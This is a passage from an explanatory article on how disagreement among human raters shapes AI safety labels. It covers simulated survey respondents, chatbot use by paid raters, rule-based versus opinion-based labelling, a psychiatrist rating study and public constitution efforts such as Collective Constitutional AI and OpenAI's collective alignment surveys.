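| Model without fine-tuning | 0.942 |
| Small human sample by itself | 0.135 |
| Model fine-tuned on the sample | 0.119 |
| Model fine-tuned with distribution shift alignment | 0.103 |

The untrained model's estimates were seven times as far from the truth as the small sample's. Ordinary fine-tuning did only slightly better than the sample, and with Llama3-8B it did slightly worse (0.139).

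Distribution shift alignment adds a second stage of training. Huang and colleagues estimate how answers typically shift between pairs of groups that differ in one respect, such as living in the city or the countryside. They then train the model to apply that shift when predicting the answers of the smaller group in each pair. Predictions for a group with ten respondents can therefore draw on data from many larger groups. The method assumes that moving from countryside to city changes answers in the same way for young and old, or for women and men. This kind of assumption can fail, as in the DICES data, where the gap between women and men ran in opposite directions in two ethnic groups.

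Huang and colleagues report that the method reduces the number of real responses needed by 53% to 69%. The averages in the table suggest a smaller saving, about 42%, because the error falls from 0.135 to 0.103 and sampling error usually falls with the square root of the sample size. The main comparison also doesn't include an ordinary regression that pools groups in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the saving requires a language model.

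The gains are smaller without any human sample for the new survey. On new questions from the World Values Survey, the method reduced Qwen3-32B's distance from 0.088 to 0.051. When the populations were also new, the distance fell from 0.101 to 0.069.

### Pilots, missing answers and mixed samples

Suh and colleagues propose using models to prepare surveys, not to replace the people who answer them. A simulated pilot could help find confusing questions, test the analysis software and suggest which groups need a larger sample. Rough estimates are good enough for these tasks, but not for choosing an experiment's sample size, because the number of participants needed is proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the effect size. If the real effect is 0.4 and the simulation gives 0.8, the researchers will recruit a quarter of the people they need.

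Language models could also fill in answers that respondents skipped. The obvious alternative is a *random forest*, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees. Ahnert and colleagues trained random forests on the real answers in each survey and treated their accuracy as the upper limit of what to expect. The best language-model methods approached that limit on some surveys. When a survey already has thousands of answers to the same question, a team has little reason to prefer a language model. A language model is more useful when a question is new and a random forest has no answers to learn from, but the language model's predictions are also hardest to check in that case.

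The strongest case is for combining a model with a smaller human sample. Suppose a model predicts the share of people who would call each of $N$ replies unsafe, and people judge a random sample of $n$ of them. With $g_i$ for the model's prediction and $y_i$ for the human answer, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (y_i - g_i)$$

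If the model's average over 10,000 replies is 30%, and people's answers on 500 of them average 4 points higher than the model's answers on the same 500, the estimate is 34%. The human sample corrects the model's bias even if the model is badly wrong, so the model affects only the precision of the estimate. Individual human votes that average 34% have a standard deviation of 0.47. If the gaps between the votes and the model's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.35, the 500 votes give about the same precision as 900 votes without the model. If the gaps vary more than the votes, adding the model makes the estimate less precise.

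Wang and Li found that adding a model's probabilities to human labels could reduce or increase the error in estimates of how much more common hate speech was on some platforms than on others. With 300 human-labelled comments alone, the typical error was 5.2 percentage points. Adding Claude Sonnet 5's probabilities reduced it to 4.8, but adding GPT-5.6 Luna's raised it to 5.8. When they also used the human labels to fit a regression that adjusted the model's probabilities, the error was below 5 points with all three models.

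The uncorrected probabilities were off by only 3.8 to 5.2 points on hate speech. But on opinion in news, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected error was 16.8 points, compared with 12.4 for the human sample alone. A team needs human labels to tell whether the uncorrected probabilities are accurate for its task. Wang and Li treated the raters' most common answer as the truth, so their results concern the majority label. The same formula works for the share of raters who object, if enough people judge each sampled item.

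### When paid participants use a chatbot

All these corrections depend on having answers that come from people rather than language models. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. A follow-up that year estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that figure. In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 34% of participants recruited through a research platform said they had used a model to help answer open-ended survey questions.

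These figures probably overstate the problem for safety labels, since clicking "safe" or "unsafe" takes less effort than writing a summary. But they also date from a time when fewer people had software that could complete a whole questionnaire. In 2025, Sean Westwood built an automated respondent that kept a consistent persona and passed 99.8% of attention checks. His test did not measure how many such programs are taking surveys.

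Even a few such participants can hide disagreement. Suppose 40% of people would call a reply unsafe, but 30% of the raters paste it into a chatbot and submit its answer, "safe". The share of "unsafe" votes falls to 28%, and the raters appear to agree more than they do. Showing raters the same item twice won't expose the problem, because a chatbot may repeat its answers more reliably than a person. Recruiting more raters from the same pool won't help either.

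Chatbot use is easier to detect in written answers than in clicks, because a choice between two buttons has no style to analyse. When most people are honest, even a fairly good detector can wrongly flag many of them. If 100 of 1,000 written answers come from a chatbot, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it flags 80 chatbot answers and 45 human ones. If everyone flagged lost their pay, more than a third of them would have done nothing wrong. A detector that looks for unusual answers could also remove sincere dissenters while missing chatbot answers that match the majority.

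## When should disagreement be kept, and when should it be settled?

The meaning of a 55–45 split among attentive raters depends on what the team asked them to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of labelling. *Descriptive* labelling asks raters what they think, as a survey does. *Prescriptive* labelling asks them to apply a written rule, whether or not they agree with it. Someone studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a platform enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets choose neither, so they don't capture people's beliefs in a usable way or apply one standard consistently.

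### The effect of a detailed rule

One study randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
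| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Members of the control group had to apply criteria, but with only a short definition they agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did. A project that defines "unsafe" in one line may therefore be collecting opinions while its managers believe raters are applying a policy.

A kappa of 0.78 shows that the raters applied the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the guidelines were good. The purpose of prescriptive labelling is to make raters set aside their own beliefs, a practice Aroyo and Welty objected to.

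### One reply under both questions

Suppose a user asks how to fast for three days, and a chatbot gives a plan and advises seeing a doctor first. Of 100 raters, 55 call the reply safe and 45 call it unsafe. If the team asked raters for their personal views, the split is the finding because it shows that people differ about fasting, and no rater needs correcting.

If the team asked whether the reply breaks a rule against "encouraging dangerous diets", the same split points to a problem. The rule may not specify whether a three-day fast counts, in which case the team has to rewrite it. Or the guidelines may state on a later page that any fast over 24 hours counts, in which case 55 people made a mistake that a majority vote would store as the label.

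*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes telling these cases apart by having raters record the guideline they applied to each item as well as the category. If the 45 cite the 24-hour limit and the 55 cite a guideline that permits general health information, the two guidelines conflict and the team has to decide which takes priority. If the 55 cite no guideline relevant to fasting, they probably overlooked the limit. The gap between expert and crowd labels in DICES may partly reflect a similar mixture of conflicting guidelines and overlooked ones.

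### The case for one answer

A filter still has to decide what to do with a reply when its label is left open. Without a written rule, that decision depends on who happens to be on the panel, so users with nearly identical requests may be treated differently. A written rule also lets outsiders see which belief the labels encode and challenge it, as Röttger and colleagues point out, but only if the company publishes the rule. Facebook didn't publish the 300-page guidelines its moderators used in 2021, and a whistleblower had to share them.

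Some questions also have factual answers. A chatbot might suggest adding vinegar to bleach for a stronger cleaner, but the mixture gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas. If 80 of 100 raters call that reply safe, they are wrong, and a soft label of 0.20 for "unsafe" would train a classifier to rate the reply as probably safe. Raters can also call a safe reply dangerous, such as an accurate one about a vaccine. In both cases the team should consult a chemist or a doctor, because adding raters would only measure how common the misconception is.

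Choosing one answer does not have to mean choosing the majority's. Suppose a reply would harm a share $p$ of its readers at a cost of $h$ each, and blocking it would deprive each of the others of a benefit $b$. Blocking is better on average when $p\,h > (1-p)\,b$, which gives the cut-off

$$p > \frac{b}{b+h}$$

A simple majority is the cut-off when the harm $h$ equals the benefit $b$. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the cut-off falls to 10%. The share of raters who object only roughly approximates $p$, because people can object to a harmless reply or fail to recognise a harmful one. A team that has stored only majority labels cannot calculate this share.

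### The case for keeping the split

A majority vote can hide the objections of the people who bear the harm. Suppose a joke targets a group that makes up 10% of the population, and 80% of that group find it harmful, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, only 26% find it harmful, so a majority vote would label it "safe". A panel of three people drawn at random would include nobody from the targeted group 73% of the time. The stored label doesn't show that most of the targeted people objected. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that avoided this problem by having women journalists label harassment aimed at women journalists.

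Later users of the data may also need a different rule. In a study covering eight countries, views on the harmfulness of sexually explicit language varied strongly, while people in every country saw support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful. A company could use one worldwide rule for support for these crimes and adjust its rule for sexually explicit language by country. If it has kept the individual answers and not just the majority labels, it can recalculate its labels when it enters a new market instead of paying for new ratings.

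Such reuse has limits. A team can't tell from a hundred opinions about the fasting plan whether the plan breaks a 24-hour limit, so a team that expects to enforce a rule should also collect labels under that rule. Apart from storage costs and the risk to raters' privacy, there is little reason not to do both. The team can store every answer and apply a rule only when the system has to act.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

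One common way to settle a safety question is to ask specialists. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how well this works for mental health. They wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD, and collected 90 replies from each of four models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute practice session with the rating scales, three certified psychiatrists separately scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each reply. Each psychiatrist then gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

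The study measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. With $\sigma^2_\mu$ for differences between replies, $\sigma^2_\rho$ for differences in the raters' strictness and $\sigma^2_e$ for everything else, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_\mu}{\sigma^2_\mu + \sigma^2_\rho + \sigma^2_e}$$

Jafari and colleagues use a benchmark in which values under 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent. The table shows four of the eight qualities and the pooled result.

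| Quality | One psychiatrist's score | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| All eight, pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 |

The interviews suggest why the psychiatrists disagreed despite their expertise. One first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it could not. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and never seek help. The third considered how a reply would come across in different cultures, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI, not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2 for boundaries. The first psychiatrist thought a suggestion to see a professional was enough,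 and gave an average score of 3.8. Psychiatric training does not settle which of these standards a chatbot should meet.

All three also lacked information they would normally have about a patient. They could not see who would read the reply, or whether that person would be better or worse months later. One of them noted that there is no objective test, like a blood test, for whether a response is good.

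Some of the study's statistical claims are too strong. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20. The study's explanation is that some raters systematically scored low when others scored high, but alpha also turns negative when raters use different parts of the scale. If one rater gave every reply a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no two raters ranked any replies in opposite orders. The abstract also states that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in the results, scores varied slightly more for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD).

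The harm scales have a more serious ambiguity. The paper first defines 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treats high harm scores as more harmful. The psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries averaged over 4.7 on both harm scales. That person found the replies almost harmless if the raters followed the first definition, or very dangerous if they followed the second.

Jafari and colleagues also claim that a larger panel could not resolve the disagreement. It could make the average more repeatable. The standard formula for the average of K raters is

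$$\text{ICC}_K = \frac{K \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (K-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

If other psychiatrists vary as these three did, averaging the scores of nine would bring reliability above 0.75, though ratings of boundaries would need 32 psychiatrists. The argument against averaging is stronger than the argument about panel size. When one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 and another gives it 2, a model trained on the average of 3 learns a compromise that matches neither psychiatrist's clinical standard.

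For boundaries, a written rule might work better than averaging. The rule could state, for example, whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, and any careful reader could then check replies against it. The psychiatrists would still disagree about what the rule should be, but they would do so once and openly instead of through 360 scores. The likelihood of harm is harder to reduce to a rule because it depends on who reads the reply. For such cases, Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their clinical approach before rating, that teams store scores by approach, and that deployed systems send the most contested kinds of reply to a person.

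The study was small, with three psychiatrists who had all trained in the United States. None rated a reply twice, so some of the apparent clash of principles may be inconsistency in individual ratings. The result is presented as an existence proof, and it is enough to show that using expert raters does not guarantee a single answer.

### Three aims for a model

Developers who keep disagreement still have to decide what a chatbot should do with it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three aims, each requiring different data. The table applies them to the proposed car ban that divides a city 55 to 45.

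| Aim | What the model does when asked about the ban | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Overton pluralism* | Sets out all the reasonable positions | The positions people hold, and a test of which are reasonable |
| *Steerable pluralism* | Answers from a requested viewpoint, such as a shopkeeper's | Judgements of whether the answer is faithful to that viewpoint |
| *Distributional pluralism* | Answers "yes" 55% of the time and "no" 45% | The response distribution of a defined population |

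Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. A team could survey people, group similar answers and poll others on whether each position is reasonable. The exact share of people who hold each position matters less than in an opinion poll, because a position held by 10% may still belong in the answer. The danger is false balance, which presents a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each position has.

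Their definition, however, counts an answer as "correct" if it can be verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. The second criterion would make a widespread but dangerous belief, such as that bleach and vinegar make a good cleaner, correct. For questions about physical danger, only verification should count.

Steerable pluralism, in which a model answers from a requested viewpoint, suits writing assistance and personalisation. The data for each viewpoint should come from people who hold it or know it well, since a model can change its answer on request and still give a stereotype. Developers also have to decide which viewpoints to exclude, such as those that amount to hate speech.

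Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys but is poorly suited to safety policy. A chatbot that matched the raters' split on the fasting plan would provide it to 55 of every 100 users who asked and refuse the other 45. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control, and that a model built this way would often express harmful opinions that are common. They also ask whose distribution a general-purpose chatbot should match, since it has no obvious target population.

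Research has concentrated on distributional and steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers with both a clear aim and a defined group of people to compare with. Some papers covered several combinations of aim and group, which brought the total to 38 combinations. Of these, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and only four Overton. None of the studies behind those four tested whether a model covers the views held within a particular country or demographic group.

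### Who chooses the panel and the weights?

Pollsters weight groups by their shares of the population. A safety team may have reasons to choose other weights, and that choice can determine the result. For example, a joke that targets a tenth of the population can get three different results, depending on the weights.

| Weights | Share who find the joke harmful |
|---|---|
| Each group's share of the population | 26% |
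| Equal weight for the two groups | 50% |
| The targeted group only | 80% |

All three calculations are correct. Weighting by population share counts every person's view equally, while counting only the targeted group gives the decision to the people with the most at stake. Jury learning lets an operator make this choice explicitly, but it does not determine which choice is fair. Standard reward models already apply one rule, the Borda count, even if nobody chose it.

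*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes a way to keep developers from choosing individual raters. It replaces the usual rater pool with a panel drawn by lot to meet demographic quotas, or weights existing raters based on such draws. The paper concedes that quotas are imperfect proxies for values, which fits the small demographic effects in PluriHarms and DIVE. Someone also has to choose the quotas, and a panel balanced by age and gender may include no one who has been through a mental health crisis. The same problem arises with experts. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, caregivers and peer support workers may judge a chatbot's replies differently from psychiatrists.

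Others want the public to be more involved in the choice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM data, argues that the pursuit of a single aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus" and calls for more open and participatory methods. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, argues that decision makers seldom listen to people's reports of their experiences with AI, and proposes turning those reports into model evaluations. Dai treats the title's question as an open problem.

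### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, put some of these ideas into practice by having members of the public write a constitution for an AI model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). A constitution is the list of written principles used to train a model in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, and excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. They did not match on race because the survey company could not track it.

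Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not meet, such as keeping up with current events. This left 275 statements.

To handle splits, the researchers used software that sorts participants into groups by how they vote. It found two. They then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group agrees:

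$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This *group-aware consensus* is meant to prevent a large group from outvoting a small one. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which produced a cut-off of 0.723. To reach it, a statement that both groups favour equally needs about 85% support in each. If one group contains two-thirds of the participants, a statement with 95% support in that group and 70% in the other has nearly 87% support overall but fails because it scores only 0.665.

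The rule protects groups that vote differently from each other, but not every minority. People with a disability, for example, would have no special protection if they were spread across both voting groups. The rule also drops any principle that divides the groups, which leaves the model with no guidance on that subject. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The cut-off is considerably stricter than a majority, but the principles still apply to users who voted against them.

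About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two models scored almost the same on language and mathematics. The public model's answers to survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group than the other model's, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

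According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in later models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the experiment showed that public drafting was feasible, but criticises Claude's current constitution for not drawing on public discourse.

### OpenAI's surveys

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge concrete examples instead of general principles. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which values might differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour.

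On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. That figure measures support for the rules only indirectly, because the ranking model had itself learned from human preferences and had to interpret vague passages. Most of the differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People tend to agree more on general principles than on how to apply them to a particular request, which may be why Anthropic's participants seemed less divided.

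OpenAI concentrated on preferences that most participants shared and left disagreement among them for future research. LLMBase's summary of the exercise, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), reports that the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. The participants' role was advisory, and OpenAI did not adopt two changes they supported. It rejected more tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale targeting, and it postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults. A company can have sensible reasons to overrule a survey about individual prompts, since a participant judging one political message is not asked to consider millions of them.

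*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up released in January 2026, keeps much more of the disagreement. The same participants had also written criteria for a good reply to each prompt and rated them from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including conflicting ones. For a prompt on the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for instance, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views.

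They tested both versions with 982 people, including 297 newcomers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply slightly more than 60% of the time. The scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking. The criteria therefore predict the crowd's ranking better than they predict individual preferences, as one would expect when people differ.

Even the full version hides disagreement once it is turned into a score, because the formula averages the ratings for each criterion. A criterion that ten people rate 8 and ten rate −8 counts the same as one that nobody cares about.

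In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is still investing in. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for AI models built by or for individual countries, would go further by having the public repeatedly draft, test, criticise and revise the principles. People could then respond to the wording based on their input, a chance OpenAI did not offer in 2025 before deciding on its changes.
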